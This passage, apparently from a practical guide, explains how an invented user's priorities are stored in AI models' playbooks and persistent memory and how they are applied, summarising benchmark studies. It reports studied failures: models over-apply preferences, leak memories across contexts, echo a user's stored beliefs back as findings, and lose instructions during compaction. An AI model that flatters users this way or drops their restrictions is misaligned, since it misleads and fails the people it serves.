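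The order corrects a default that a general statement of values might not. Suppose Dana had told the assistant only that she values deep work. On the Tuesday when she had fourteen unread messages, it could have replied: "Your writing comes first today. Before you start, the dean's office needs figures by noon, and you have thirteen other unread messages." This reply agrees with her values, but it leaves her thinking about the dean's figures. With the playbook, the reply would be closer to: "You're free until 11:30. Today's goal is the discussion section. No exceptions."

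Dana's full preference file should already keep the dean's message out of the reply. The playbook adds instructions on where to find the writing goal, what to mention first and when to stop. It also puts settling the day's goal before reading any mail, which should make the assistant less likely to treat the dean's deadline as the day's main work, though no study cited here has tested that. Some ordering errors remained in Xu and colleagues' test, so a written order may not be enough on its own, but Dana's briefing is much shorter than their plans.

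### Who should write it

SkillsBench tests whether written procedures, called skills, help agents. It has 87 tasks in eight fields, from flood analysis to office work, and a script that passes or fails each attempt. Li and colleagues ran 18 combinations of a model and an agent program on every task, three times without skills and three times with curated ones. People had prepared the curated skills independently of the benchmark, and reviewers rejected any that gave away the answer to a particular task.

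On average, the curated skills raised the pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by 4 to 26 percentage points. In three combinations, Li and colleagues also asked the model to write its own skills before a fresh session attempted the task.

| Agent | No skill | Skills the model wrote | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
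| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The models did worse with skills they had written themselves than with no skills, and bad advice was only part of the reason. In ten of twelve Codex and Gemini runs that Li and colleagues examined, the agent never read or mentioned the skill. In Claude Code, writing the skill sometimes took up effort that should have gone into the task. Some skills were wrong. One replaced a careful analysis of radar data with a script whose checks were too loose to catch its implausible results.

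Curated skills helped most in fields where models are likely to lack the specialist procedure. They added 29 points in natural science, compared with 12 in software engineering. On a task that involved identifying floods from river records, the pass rate rose from 1.9% to 68.5% when the skill named the statistical method that the US Geological Survey uses. Dana's briefing is similar in that a model can't know her procedure unless she provides it. But SkillsBench, like the studies of context files, marks every agent against the same answers, so its percentages don't predict how much a playbook would reduce her priority gap.

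*Evolve Where It Matters* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can improve a skill it has written by trying it out. After each failed attempt, the model revised the skill and a fresh session tried the same task again, for up to five rounds. The table gives the number of SkillsBench tasks solved out of 87.

| Agent | No skill | First skill the model wrote | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
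| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 39 | 35 | 59 |
| Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 32 | 34 | 54 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenHands | 35 | 30 | 54 |

Part of the improvement comes from having more attempts. When Tan and colleagues ran the first skill five more times without changing it, the three agents passed 48, 44 and 45 tasks at least once. Revision therefore accounts for roughly ten more tasks per agent. The models also had a script that showed whether each attempt had passed, and they revised each skill on the same task they were scored on.

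These results support the way Dana divided the work on her preference file, with the model drafting and her correcting. If she asked for a morning-briefing playbook without telling the model anything about herself, it would probably write down its own default order, with unread messages near the top.

### How long it should be

Curated skills made agents do worse on 13 of the 87 tasks. Li and colleagues found that the harmful skills often prescribed a single heavy procedure, with no simpler alternative and no guidance on when to use it. Dana's playbook includes a shorter version for teaching days and instructions for when the calendar is unavailable.

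The length of the documentation also seemed to matter. Skills with short documentation raised pass rates by 19 points and those with standard-length documentation by 21.5, while those with the longest raised them by 0.7. The 0.7 figure comes from only five tasks, and the groups contained different tasks, so length may not explain the difference.

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues instead that playbooks should be long and detailed because models can pick out what is relevant. *GenericAgent* (2026) disagrees, arguing that irrelevant text competes for the model's attention and that models find it harder to use information in the middle of a long context. The disagreement matters less for simple tasks, since Zhang and colleagues accept that some need only one reusable rule. Dana's briefing is fairly simple, so she can keep the playbook short as long as she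 doesn't cut the exceptions.

### Revising it without losing detail

A model that shortens a playbook may cut details that matter. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that rewrote all its notes after each task in AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps, including email. After 60 rounds, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it achieved without notes. The researchers call this *context collapse*. This is one example from an earlier method, but any system that lets a model rewrite the whole text runs the same risk.

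Their alternative is to keep the playbook as separate items, each with an identifier and counts of how often it has helped or harmed. After a task, the model works out what went right or wrong and proposes a few new or changed items. An ordinary program merges these and removes duplicates, so the model never rewrites the whole playbook. With this method, DeepSeek-V3.1's average score on AppWorld rose from 42.4% to 59.4% when it could learn from correct answers, and to 57.2% when it had only signals such as whether its code had run.

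The method depends on good feedback. On a task of labelling financial documents, accuracy rose from 70.7% to 76.7% when the model revised its playbook using correct answers, but fell to 67.3% when it revised without them. A morning briefing has no correct answers to check against, only Dana's opinion. If the assistant treats her silence as approval, it may mistake a bad briefing for a good one when she was too busy to complain, so she should occasionally tell it that a briefing was right.

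Before changing a line, Dana should check whether the assistant followed it. Tan and colleagues had a model label each instruction as followed, not followed, or not relevant to that run. When they removed the labels, the number of initially failed SkillsBench tasks that GPT-5.5 went on to solve fell from 24 to 19. The labels point to different repairs:

- If the briefing ends with an offer to go through her inbox, the assistant has broken step 6. The rule is right, so Dana should make it more prominent or easier to follow.
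- If the briefing includes a routine message from the dean about a student's funding, the assistant may have followed step 4 correctly. In that case the exception for students is too broad, and Dana should narrow it.
- If nobody has reported that her child is ill, step 5 hasn't been relevant yet. That is no reason to delete it.

Dana should judge an edit over several mornings, because one good briefing doesn't prove that it worked. Tan and colleagues reran the revised skills three times on the 52 tasks that GPT-5.5 had failed at first. Their own method had solved 24 of these, and its skills solved an average of 22 in the reruns. An earlier method, SkillRevise, had solved 17, but its skills averaged only 7.3, about the same as the unrevised ones.

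### Getting a spoken correction into the playbook

Dana will usually notice a mistake while reading the briefing and correct it in the conversation. The correction is lost when the session ends unless something saves it. In Town, the user can say "from now on", and the assistant stores the preference and decides whether it applies everywhere or to one routine. Town recommends this over editing the routine's instructions because it is often easier.

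This is convenient, but the instructions and the stored corrections can become inconsistent, and the assistant may misjudge how widely a correction applies. Suppose the briefing lists a weekly seminar as Dana's first commitment and she says, "I never go to that." If the assistant applies this only to the briefing, it will still treat the hour as busy when it schedules a meeting. If she says, "Stop telling me about the dean," and the assistant applies that everywhere, the dean's messages may disappear from her 16:00 summary as well.

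Dana can avoid both errors by asking the assistant to propose each edit before saving it. The assistant should show her the old line and the new one, and say whether the change belongs in the preference file, the playbook or only today's conversation. The seminar correction applies everywhere, so it goes in the preference file. The file already covers the correction about the dean, which applies before 16:00, so Dana should find out why the assistant didn't follow the existing rule.

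Dana should also keep each old version of the playbook and a dated list of her corrections in her own words. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) recommends keeping an unaltered record and deriving working notes from it, because a rewrite can remove details that nobody can restore without another copy. If a later edit drops the rule about clashing commitments, she can copy it back from the previous version.

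## Keeping priorities in persistent memory

*Persistent memory* consists of notes that a system saves in one session and supplies to the model in later ones. It lets Dana correct her assistant once in conversation without ever opening a file, but she gives up some control over what the notes contain and when the model sees them.

### From remark to note and back

Suppose Dana tells her assistant, "Until the grant is in, treat the funder's emails as urgent." Garg, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MemFail*, describe a memory system as three operations: summarising a conversation, storing the result, and retrieving it later. For Dana's remark, that means roughly the following:

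1. The system decides whether the remark is worth keeping.
2. A model rewrites it as a short note.
3. The system adds the note to its store, where it may replace an older one.
4. In a later session, the system searches for relevant notes or loads all of them into the context window.
5. The model reads the note and acts on it, or doesn't.

As a hypothetical example, if each of the first four steps worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, the right note would reach the model only 66% of the time. Garg and colleagues also found that different memory systems fail at different steps, so a habit that protects Dana in one product may do little in another.

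### What the system keeps

How a user words a remark affects whether a system stores it. *The hedge doesn't get saved* (2026), a short lesson for office workers, summarises a benchmark by Mao and colleagues in which AI agents decided for themselves what to store. In one agent program, the share of claims stored ranged from 8% to 89% depending on how the user framed the same content. The agents were least likely to store tentative personal opinions, and far more likely to store procedures and anything presented as a note to remember. So an agent may not store "I suppose the funder matters more just now", but probably will if the user adds "Remember this". The tests used open-source programs and tasks designed to provoke errors, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the percentages.

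*Beyond Memory Construction* (2026) reports that two memory programs, Mem0 and MemU, wrote fewer and less informative notes as sessions grew longer. Such a program might record Dana's remark during a two-minute chat but miss it during a whole afternoon of work on the grant budget.

Systems also store things they shouldn't. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), a simulated user made an offhand remark during a chat about something else, such as organising a garage, and five models then wrote memory notes. Depending on the model, 78% to 100% of the notes mentioned anxiety, numbers or forms, compared with at most 5% when the user hadn't made the remark. The notes recorded a passing remark as a lasting trait, though only DeepSeek clearly acted on it by leaving more information out of a later answer. If Dana groans that she can't face the accounts today, a system might record that she avoids financial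 email, a priority she wouldn't endorse.

### What the rewriting removes

Priorities often depend on conditions that are easy to lose in a summary. In one example from Garg and colleagues, an invented character builds clockwork automatons only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The stored notes included that he builds them and keeps a motivation chart, but not the threshold. When asked whether he would start one at 5 out of 10, the model answered "probably not", then suggested he might tinker. When the researchers spread a condition over several sentences, all four memory systems they tested lost or altered important details. Using a stronger model inside the memory system generally didn't help.

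Memory systems can also lose words that mark something as temporary. Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, gave Mem0 statements containing "for now" or "at the moment". It dropped "for now" from 91 of 128 notes and "at the moment" from 104, usually leaving only a date. Three models also changed verb forms when they wrote notes on matched pairs of statements such as "I am working at Corvida" and "I work at Corvida". In 210 of 381 pairs, the model changed the first form to the second and left the second unchanged. No model did the reverse in any pair.

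Notes usually describe people in the simple present, which might explain the change, but Panthi and colleagues didn't test the cause. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) offers a broader explanation. Developers tune memory systems for short notes and accurate retrieval, and hedges and dates take up space without containing the answer. The paper also cites a study by Kwon, in which 55% of notes based on conversational hearsay left out signs of how reliable the claim was, compared with 7% of notes based on business email. In 51.4% of episodes in Mao and colleagues' benchmark, the stored version expressed more confidence than the user had.

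Explicit end dates did much better, surviving in all three memory systems that Panthi and colleagues tested. This suggests that Dana can protect a temporary priority simply by stating the date it ends.

### One condition, a month later

Dana makes her remark about the funder on 2 November. She submits the application on 20 November. The system could have stored either of these notes:

- "On 2 November 2026 Dana said: 'Until the grant is in, treat the funder's emails as urgent.'"
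- "Dana treats funder emails as urgent."

On 10 November the two notes lead to the same behaviour, because the funder's emails are urgent that week. If Dana tested her assistant then, she would find nothing wrong.

At 9:10 on 2 December, the funder emails her a survey about the application form. An assistant with the second note interrupts her writing, because nothing in the note suggests that it is out of date. Her preference file has a rule against such interruptions. The note was a legitimate exception to that rule in November, but it has become a permanent one that she never agreed to. She may not connect the interruption with something she said a month ago.

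The first note gives the assistant a reason to check whether the grant is in, for which it can look for a confirmation email from the funder. If it finds one, it can hold the survey until 16:00. If it can't tell, it can hold the survey and ask Dana then. The note also preserves an ambiguity that the shorter one hides, because "in" could mean that she has submitted the application or that the money has arrived.

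Dana's exception would be safer if it gave both the event and the date: "Until I submit the grant application, due 20 November 2026. Ask me on that day whether this still applies." The condition would have been easier to keep if she had said only "until 20 November", but if the funder had then extended the deadline by a week, the exception would have ended when she needed it most.

### Notes that outlive their purpose

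A model can use an expired note even when the note includes its end date. In one of Panthi and colleagues' tests, models used 59 or 60 of 60 facts whose stated end month had passed. In another test, models saw the date the note was written and today's date, and could answer "unknown". Every model gave that answer for at least 92 of the 94 to 96 expired facts it saw. The tests differed in several other ways, so the dates may not explain the whole improvement.

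Models also differ in how readily they act on an old note. Panthi and colleagues gave models a dated note and a request, and let them either use the note or check it with the user first. With notes eight months old, GLM-5.2 acted without asking on 64% of "works" notes and 40% of "is working" notes. Gemma 4 31B never asked. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 asked about every note at least a month old, which is safer but could mean Dana has to answer many questions in a morning.

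Keeping the user's own words seems to help. GLM-5.2 hardly distinguished between temporary and standing facts when they were stored as free-text notes, but it did so again when a model stored each fact as a record containing the original sentence, a short version, its grammatical form and the date. Extra fields can mislead models, though, which became more confident that a temporary fact still held when a memory system showed an empty end date as "valid until: not set". The facts were synthetic, and Panthi and colleagues counted how often models acted without asking but did not measure how often this caused harm.

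Replacing a note is difficult because the system must decide whether a new statement contradicts an old one. Garg and colleagues describe two opposite errors. A system may keep "Dan likes pizza" after Dan says he now hates it, or reject "Dan likes burgers" because it already has a note about pizza. Dana's notes about Ines and Farid should coexist, since both students may interrupt her. But if she says "The grant's in!", the system should retire the note about the funder, even though she hasn't mentioned email. To avoid relying on that inference, she can say, "Delete the note about treating the funder's emails as urgent."

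Adding a warning to a bad note may not fix it. *The hedge doesn't get saved* reports Kwon's finding that labels added afterwards didn't reliably repair a stored memory, but stating the same constraint more than once restored correct decisions.

### Finding the right note

Some systems search for notes whose meaning resembles the current request. This works if Dana asks about the funder, but "Good morning, what does today look like?" has little in common with a note about a grant. Her exceptions may also be spread over several notes, and the search could miss the one about the school. Loading every note avoids the search but uses more of the context window and brings in more irrelevant material.

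*PERMA* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests memory on preferences that emerge gradually. Its histories cover ten simulated users, with more than 800 events across some 20 topics. A user might reveal a preference in one session and refine it in another. In a noisier version, users also leave out information, change the subject, contradict themselves or switch language.

The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini when it received the full history, passages found by plain search, or notes from a memory system. The "correct" columns give its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about one topic. The last two columns show how often its first written reply satisfied a simulated user when no noise was added.

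| What GPT-4o-mini received | Tokens | Correct, clean | Correct, noisy | First reply, one topic | First reply, several topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 34,079 | 78.0% | 76.6% | – | – |
| Plain search | 929 | 70.2% | 71.9% | 46.1% | 20.4% |
| MemOS | 709 | 81.1% | 85.3% | 54.8% | 30.6% |
| Memobase | 1,033 | 73.3% | 68.3% | 50.4% | 33.1% |
| EverMemOS | 3,231 | 72.8% | 69.5% | 50.8% | 26.8% |
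| Mem0 | 340 | 68.6% | 66.0% | 47.5% | 28.0% |
| LightMem | 297 | 65.7% | 67.1% | 53.2% | 27.4% |
| Supermemory | 94 | 65.5% | 67.4% | 50.1% | 24.8% |

*Token counts are for the clean, single-topic questions.*

Only MemOS beat the full history, and one of its creators is also an author of *PERMA*. The other systems used much less text but lost some accuracy. Liu and colleagues write that memory systems improved in noisy conversations, perhaps because a contradiction draws attention to the preference. In the table, though, three of the six systems improved and three got worse.

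The last column matters more for Dana, because her morning briefing combines her calendar, her writing and several kinds of email. When a request needed preferences from several topics, at most a third of first replies satisfied the simulated user. Retrieving 20 notes instead of 10 made most of the memory systems worse, apparently because the extra notes were irrelevant. Accuracy also fell when the question came at the end of the history, with sessions on other topics between it and the relevant ones. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and a stronger one might make better use of the same notes.

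### Why not keep the whole history?

A system could avoid lossy notes by giving the model every past conversation. In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well models follow a preference revealed somewhere in a long history. They invented 100 users whose preferences emerged from experience. For example, a user plans to go to the gym in one session, has given up by the next, and enjoys a dance class in a third. The user then asks a question, such as how to stay active, without repeating the preference. Claude Sonnet 4 rated each answer from 1 to 5 on whether it showed awareness of the preference, fitted it and was useful.

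The researchers lengthened the histories from about 2,000 tokens to 142,000 by adding unrelated conversations. Ratings for GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell on all three measures at each increase. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed no consistent decline, but ratings can't fall much if a model already makes little use of a preference in a short history.

Guo and colleagues also tested the effect of distance by comparing two histories of 142,000 tokens. One scattered the unrelated conversations among the user's own, and the other put 105,000 tokens of these conversations at the end, just before the question. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini did worse with the second history. The other three models in this comparison showed no significant drop across all three measures.

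A one-sentence reminder to recall the user's preferences helped the two GPT-5 models about as much as supplying the five most relevant past exchanges, except at 247,000 tokens, where supplying the exchanges worked better. In a small additional test with Qwen3-235B, Mem0's notes worked better than exchanges found by search when users had revealed a preference only through experience, with average awareness scores of 4.29 and 3.70. The scores were almost equal, at 4.48 and 4.45, when users had stated the preference directly.

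Dana therefore has good reason to state her priorities outright, whichever method her product uses. Her remark about the funder would be a harder test than any Guo and colleagues ran, because they didn't include preferences that change or depend on a condition.

### What users can see and edit

According to *The hedge doesn't get saved*, the major assistants store a tidied summary of what users tell them rather than their exact words. Anthropic describes Claude's memory as organised entries that the system builds and updates over time. Microsoft states in its May 2026 documentation that Copilot's memory is on by default and that administrators can turn it off but can't filter what it stores. Products with a memory panel show the notes, but none shows the user's original sentence beside them. Dana could read "treats funder emails as urgent" there and think it looked right, because she did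 say something like that.

The panel may also be incomplete. In *We Are Not Talking About AI Memory Enough* (July 2025), Joshi compared ChatGPT's list of saved memories with its answer when she asked what it knew about her personal life, and the two didn't fully match. She thought ChatGPT had probably also searched her past chats, which it could do through a separate feature. She found Gemini's memory settings rudimentary. Some assistants let users turn memory off, but she wanted finer control, such as a rule that health conversations should never affect work tasks.

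These products change often, so Dana should test her own. She can tell the assistant something harmless and temporary, read the note it saves, and then ask about it in a new chat. If the assistant can still answer after she deletes the note, it is probably drawing on past conversations, and she will need to delete or exclude those too.

A model may not follow a preference even when its memory records it correctly. Joshi repeatedly told ChatGPT to ask her reflective questions one at a time. Several saved memories recorded this instruction accurately, but ChatGPT didn't follow it reliably.

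### Losing an instruction during a session

An instruction given in conversation can be lost before the session ends. Suppose Dana asks her assistant to sort two years of email and adds, "Don't archive anything from the funder." The job takes hours, and the emails the assistant reads fill its context window. Many agent programs then use *compaction*, which replaces the earlier text with a summary so that the work can continue, but the summary may omit Dana's instruction.

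From then on, the model works from the summary. If the summary includes "sorted 1,400 of 3,000 messages" but omits Dana's restriction, the model has no record of it and reverts to its default. A restriction is easy to leave out because it may not have mattered yet. The assistant might have sorted only newsletters so far, so its record of progress wouldn't mention the funder. The same can happen without a summary when ChatGPT drops part of a long conversation.

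Long jobs may need several rounds of compaction, and any round could drop the sentence. The context collapse described earlier shows how suddenly this can happen.

*FlexA-Mem* (2026) proposes a design that makes such losses recoverable. For each past part of a session, the system writes a record of up to 80 words and keeps the exact original text. When the list of records grows too long, the system merges up to four of the oldest into one but leaves the original text unchanged. A later step can then go back to what Dana said, if something prompts the system to look.

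A preference file exists outside the conversation, so a program can reload it after compaction. Dana should check whether her program does this. If an instruction has to last through a long job, she can put it in the file, or split the job into shorter sessions and repeat the instruction at the start of each.

### Memory or a file

Memory's main advantage is that it takes the user almost no effort. Dana won't open a settings page to record that Farid's thesis is due in March, but a system that saves the remark when she mentions it may help her in ways she wouldn't have thought to ask for. A preference file contains only what she remembered to write, and it goes out of date too.

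The file is much easier to check than memory. Dana can read the exact text that the product loads, and it changes only when she edits it or approves a change. With memory, she has to check whether the system stored her remark, kept its conditions, removed the old note and retrieved the new one. None of these studies compares memory with a file for one person's priorities, but a file avoids most of the errors they found.

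She can therefore choose where to keep each priority by how much harm an error would do. The rule about her child's school belongs in the file, where no model will rewrite it. The exception for the funder belongs there too, with its end date, because a wrong version would interrupt her for months. Her preference for afternoon trains can stay in memory, since a mistake would do little harm and she would notice it when the assistant suggested a ticket. Once a month she can read the saved notes, move anything she would hate to lose into the file, and delete any priority she doesn't recognise.

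## Deciding when a stored priority applies

Even when Dana's assistant stores her priorities correctly and finds them at the right moment, it can still serve her badly by ignoring a priority or by applying one in a situation where she would set it aside.

At nine one morning, Dana types, "I need someone to give a lecture. How should I go about finding them?" If she is filling a guest slot next month, her dislike of interruptions should shape the answer, so the assistant can draft an email for her to send at 16:00. If her colleague Tomasz has just gone into hospital and his class starts at eleven, the assistant should suggest phoning people straight away and show her any reply as soon as it arrives. Dana dislikes interruptions just as much in the second case, but acting on that preference would leave Tomasz's students without a teacher.

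*Preference selectivity* means applying a stored preference where it fits and leaving it out where it doesn't. Following Dana's file would be a mistake here, because the assistant would hold all her email until 16:00, including a message from someone who could take the eleven o'clock class. The file is accurate and up to date, but she wrote it with an ordinary morning in mind.

### Jokes in a loan application

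The simplest failures involve tone. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models writing to other people on a user's behalf leave out the user's preferences where they don't belong. Each of its ten invented users had about 150 stored facts, including five preferences about how the assistant should write: a persona, a format, a tone, habits such as emojis, and a nickname. The model wrote for each user in 39 formal situations, such as resolving a tax discrepancy or applying for a loan. Three of the paper's authors judged which preferences suited each message, and the study kept only the cases on which all three agreed. On average, 1.7 of the five preferences suited the message. For example, a letter to a tax official could keep bold formatting but should drop a humorous tone.

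One model misapplied a stored preference and addressed a bank's loan officer as "Financial Wizard". All ten models could list every stored preference when asked, so forgetting didn't cause such errors. The table shows how often four of the models used a preference where it didn't belong and where it did, first with the usual instructions and then with a prompt to suppress unsuitable preferences.

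| Model | Used where wrong | With the prompt | Used where right | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 12.8% | 88.7% | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% | 40.7% | 87.6% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% | 14.0% | 87.9% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 21.5% | 87.3% | 86.6% |

The prompt removed most of the errors for two models and about half or a third for the others, with little effect on the use of preferences that belonged. These models are now about a year old, and everybody agreed on the cases. People have no shared sense of when Dana would accept an interruption, as they do of how to write to a bank.

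### The same request in two situations

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) presents 1,227 pairs of cases like Dana's two mornings. Each pair keeps the stored preference and the request the same but changes the circumstances, so that the preference should guide the answer in only one case. The pairs cover 45 preferences on topics such as food, films and daily routines. They vary eight kinds of circumstance, including the user's companions, the occasion, time pressure, who benefits, the user's role, the resources available, and the user's physical or emotional state.

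In one pair of cases, the user thinks food is worth ordering only if it is spicy enough to numb the mouth, and asks what to order at a noodle place. Nobody is sharing the bowl in the first case. In the second, the user is sharing it with someone who has been hiccuping since trying the table sauce.

Eight models faced each pair in two tests. In the first, they chose from four replies, of which one followed the preference, two departed from it and one answered a different question. In the second, they wrote their own answers. For the first test, Lu and colleagues measured selectivity as

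$$\text{selectivity} = \text{use where it fits} - \text{use where it does not}$$

A model that always follows the preference scores $100 - 100 = 0$, and one that never follows it also scores 0. A perfectly selective model scores 100. The first three columns of figures below come from the choice test and the last two from the writing test.

| Model | Chose it where it fitted | Chose it where it didn't | Selectivity | Used it in both written answers | Both written answers right |
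|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.4% | 11.5% | 64.9 | 88.7% | 9.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 76.0% | 18.3% | 57.6 | 83.6% | 10.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.2% | 14.7% | 56.6 | 71.0% | 17.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 75.1% | 18.4% | 56.6 | 90.8% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.9% | 22.9% | 56.0 | 75.1% | 18.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 76.4% | 23.0% | 53.5 | 81.3% | 13.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 71.6% | 20.3% | 51.3 | 81.2% | 12.7% |
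| Grok 4.6 | 75.1% | 57.4% | 17.7 | 92.0% | 3.6% |

Most of the models were fairly good at picking the right reply, but when they wrote their own, all eight usually followed the preference in both situations. In another pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured single-origin coffee is at a market with just enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 chose the reply that recommended the urn coffee, but in its own answer it told the user to skip it and visit another shop later. An assistant that made the same mistake with Dana might advise her to finish her writing and look for cover in the afternoon.

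The difference between the written and choice tests may be smaller than it looks. Another model judged the written answers, and even implicit reliance on the preference counted as use. For the shared noodles, one acceptable reply in the choice test was a milder hot pot with chilli oil on the side, which might have counted as a failure if a model had written it. The choice scores are probably too high. Five models still had a selectivity of 28 to 37 points when they couldn't see the preference, so they must have been able to infer part of the answer from the circumstances and the replies.

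A preference can influence an answer to different degrees. Another benchmark, *RPEval* (Feng and colleagues, 2026), has 953 test cases about whether a preference should be ignored, support the answer or dominate it. In one case, a user who likes challenging routes is planning an outing with children. Dana's dislike of interruptions can dominate the plan for next month's guest lecture, but the assistant should ignore it while finding someone for eleven o'clock. If Tomasz needed cover for next Monday instead, her preference could support the answer. The assistant might suggest sending the whole department one message with a deadline for replies, which would save her a morning of phone calls.

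### Why a relevance filter isn't enough

A memory system that supplies only relevant notes can still supply one that shouldn't change the answer. Dana's note about interruptions is relevant to both of her mornings, because both involve contacting people before 16:00. When Lu and colleagues gave a classifier only the preference and the request, it marked the preference for use in both halves of 99.4% of the pairs. A second classifier, which also saw the circumstances, judged the preference relevant in both halves of 98.6%. When it had to judge separately whether the preference applied, it reached a selectivity of 62.7, close to the best model in the choice test. A memory system therefore needs one check for whether a note is about the subject and another for whether it should change the answer.

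Shortening the list of notes didn't help either. When it was cut from 16 notes to five (the target preference and four related notes), four of five models applied the preference more often in cases where it didn't fit.

Filters work against notes that don't belong in the conversation. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 200 requests where memories from one part of a user's life could leak into another, 200 where memories could make the model too agreeable, and 100 where the model needed the memories. The median model failed 53% of the leakage items, with failure rates ranging from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a reasoning version of Qwen3. Replacing the memories with random ones from other items cut failures by a factor of between two and twelve, so the particular memories caused most of the failures.

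Pulipaka and colleagues searched for combinations of memories and requests that made models fail, so these rates don't describe everyday use. They also counted an item as failed if any one of three answers went wrong. If each answer independently had a 22% chance of failing, 53% of items would fail.

In one common error, models attributed the user's characteristics to other people. Items built around this error had an average failure rate of 45%. In Dana's emergency, the assistant might assume that her colleagues hate morning calls because she does, and suggest waiting until lunchtime to phone them.

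Pulipaka and colleagues also tried supplying only memories whose similarity to the request passed a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0% to 60% cut the average leakage rate from 50% to zero, but models failed 97% of the items where they needed a memory, up from 20%. When another model selected the memories instead, leakage fell from 50% to 31%, and failures on items that needed a memory rose from 19% to 27%.

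### When a priority turns into an opinion

Stored priorities can also distort answers to factual questions. Suppose Dana's notes include "Morning email ruins concentration", and she asks whether her department should ban email before noon. She wants to know what such bans do for people whose work differs from hers. An assistant that recommends the ban because it matches her notes is wrongly using her preference as evidence.

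Agreement of this kind was the most common failure in *PersistBench*. The median model failed 97.8% of the items, and even the best model, GPT-5.2, failed 59%. The requests were neutral, but the memories contained a belief, a claim to expertise or something about the user's identity. Models failed substantially less often with memory switched off. The warnings about search and repeated answers apply here too, but rates this high leave little doubt that current designs are prone to this failure. Using another model to select memories made almost no difference, presumably because the user's opinion on a subject looks relevant enough to retrieve.

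A model can repeat a note such as "Morning email ruins concentration" back to Dana as if it were a finding, because the note makes a claim about everyone. Wording the note as "I don't read email before 16:00" lowers that risk, because it describes only what she does.

### Do models that follow better also over-apply more?

Yoon and colleagues conclude that models that use preferences more where they belong also use them more where they don't. Their results support this only weakly. Across their ten models, the correlation between the two is about 0.49, but it falls to about 0.07 without Mistral 7B, a small model that used few preferences in either case. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were almost equally good at applying suitable preferences, yet Gemini misapplied unsuitable ones twice as often.

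The other tests gave similar results. In *PairPref*'s choice test, the eight models followed a fitting preference 71% to 79% of the time, but their misuse ranged from 11.5% to 57.4%. In *PersistBench*, models that made better use of helpful memories leaked somewhat more, but the correlation was only 0.38. Claude Opus 4.5 missed just 2% of the helpful memories and leaked on 18% of items. A model can evidently be good at both, so Dana shouldn't choose one that ignores her preferences more often in the hope that it will also over-apply them less.

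Having a model reason in text before it answers has mixed effects. For the two model families that Yoon and colleagues compared, reasoning increased both correct and incorrect use of preferences. In *PersistBench*, the reasoning version leaked less than the ordinary one for Kimi K2 but more for Qwen3. When the prompt in *BenchPreS* asked for selectivity, the reasoning version of Qwen3 did better than the ordinary one on both measures. In the successful cases that Yoon and colleagues examined, the model listed the stored preferences, considered whether each one suited the recipient, and ruled some out before writing.

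Prompts helped less in *PairPref*. An instruction that distinguished whether a preference was true from whether it applied cut Claude Opus 5's wrong choices from 11.5% to 3.6%, but it also made seven of the eight models less likely to follow the preference when it did apply. The five models with results for written answers still used the preference both times in 54% to 85.5% of pairs. GPT-6 Astra improved most clearly, getting both answers right in 26.8% of pairs, up from 17.9%. A general instruction to be selective is therefore worth adding to Dana's file, but she can't rely on it.

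### When her own record disagrees with itself

Sometimes the circumstances don't settle whether a preference applies, because the user's past behaviour supports more than one answer and the request leaves out the information needed to choose between them. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, call this *irreducible conflict*. They built 541 cases around 40 invented people. In some, a preference depends on a context that the request doesn't mention. In others, two sources disagree, such as a written policy and an exception that someone granted by phone. In the rest, the person keeps changing their behaviour without settling into a pattern.

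Their examples of unsettled behaviour include how people triage email. Suppose Dana's saved notes from last year, before she wrote her file, record the following:

- In February she missed a contract deadline and began sorting every message at 8:30.
- By April nothing else had gone wrong, and she stopped.
- In September she overlooked an invoice, which cost her group a piece of equipment, and she went back to sorting at 8:30.
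- By November she had stopped again.
- All year, she read messages from the school as soon as they arrived.

In December she asks, "Can you help me get my email working well?"

Neither "always triage" nor "never triage" fits what she wants. Always triaging would treat her reaction to two mistakes that caused losses as a permanent wish, and would take back the mornings she has twice reclaimed. Never triaging would ignore that she returned to strict sorting after each loss, so she does care about missing things, and that she never stopped reading messages from the school. Following the latest note would produce "always" in October and "never" in December, without accounting for why she keeps switching.

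In her record, the school's messages came first in both strict and relaxed periods, so the assistant can act on that exception without asking. It can't tell from the record whether something has just gone wrong or whether she would like to stop switching. It could cover both in one question: "Has something slipped through recently, or would you like a lighter check that you could keep up all year?"

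The assistant should ask a question when the answer would change what it does and guessing would, on average, waste more of the user's time than asking. If the assistant is 80% sure, and a wrong guess would waste 20 minutes of Dana's time, guessing wastes four minutes on average. A ten-second question is better if she is already talking to the assistant. If the question would interrupt her writing, she may lose more than four minutes, and the assistant should instead do something she can easily undo. For example, it could check her mail for deadlines at 16:00 every day for two weeks, then ask her whether to continue.

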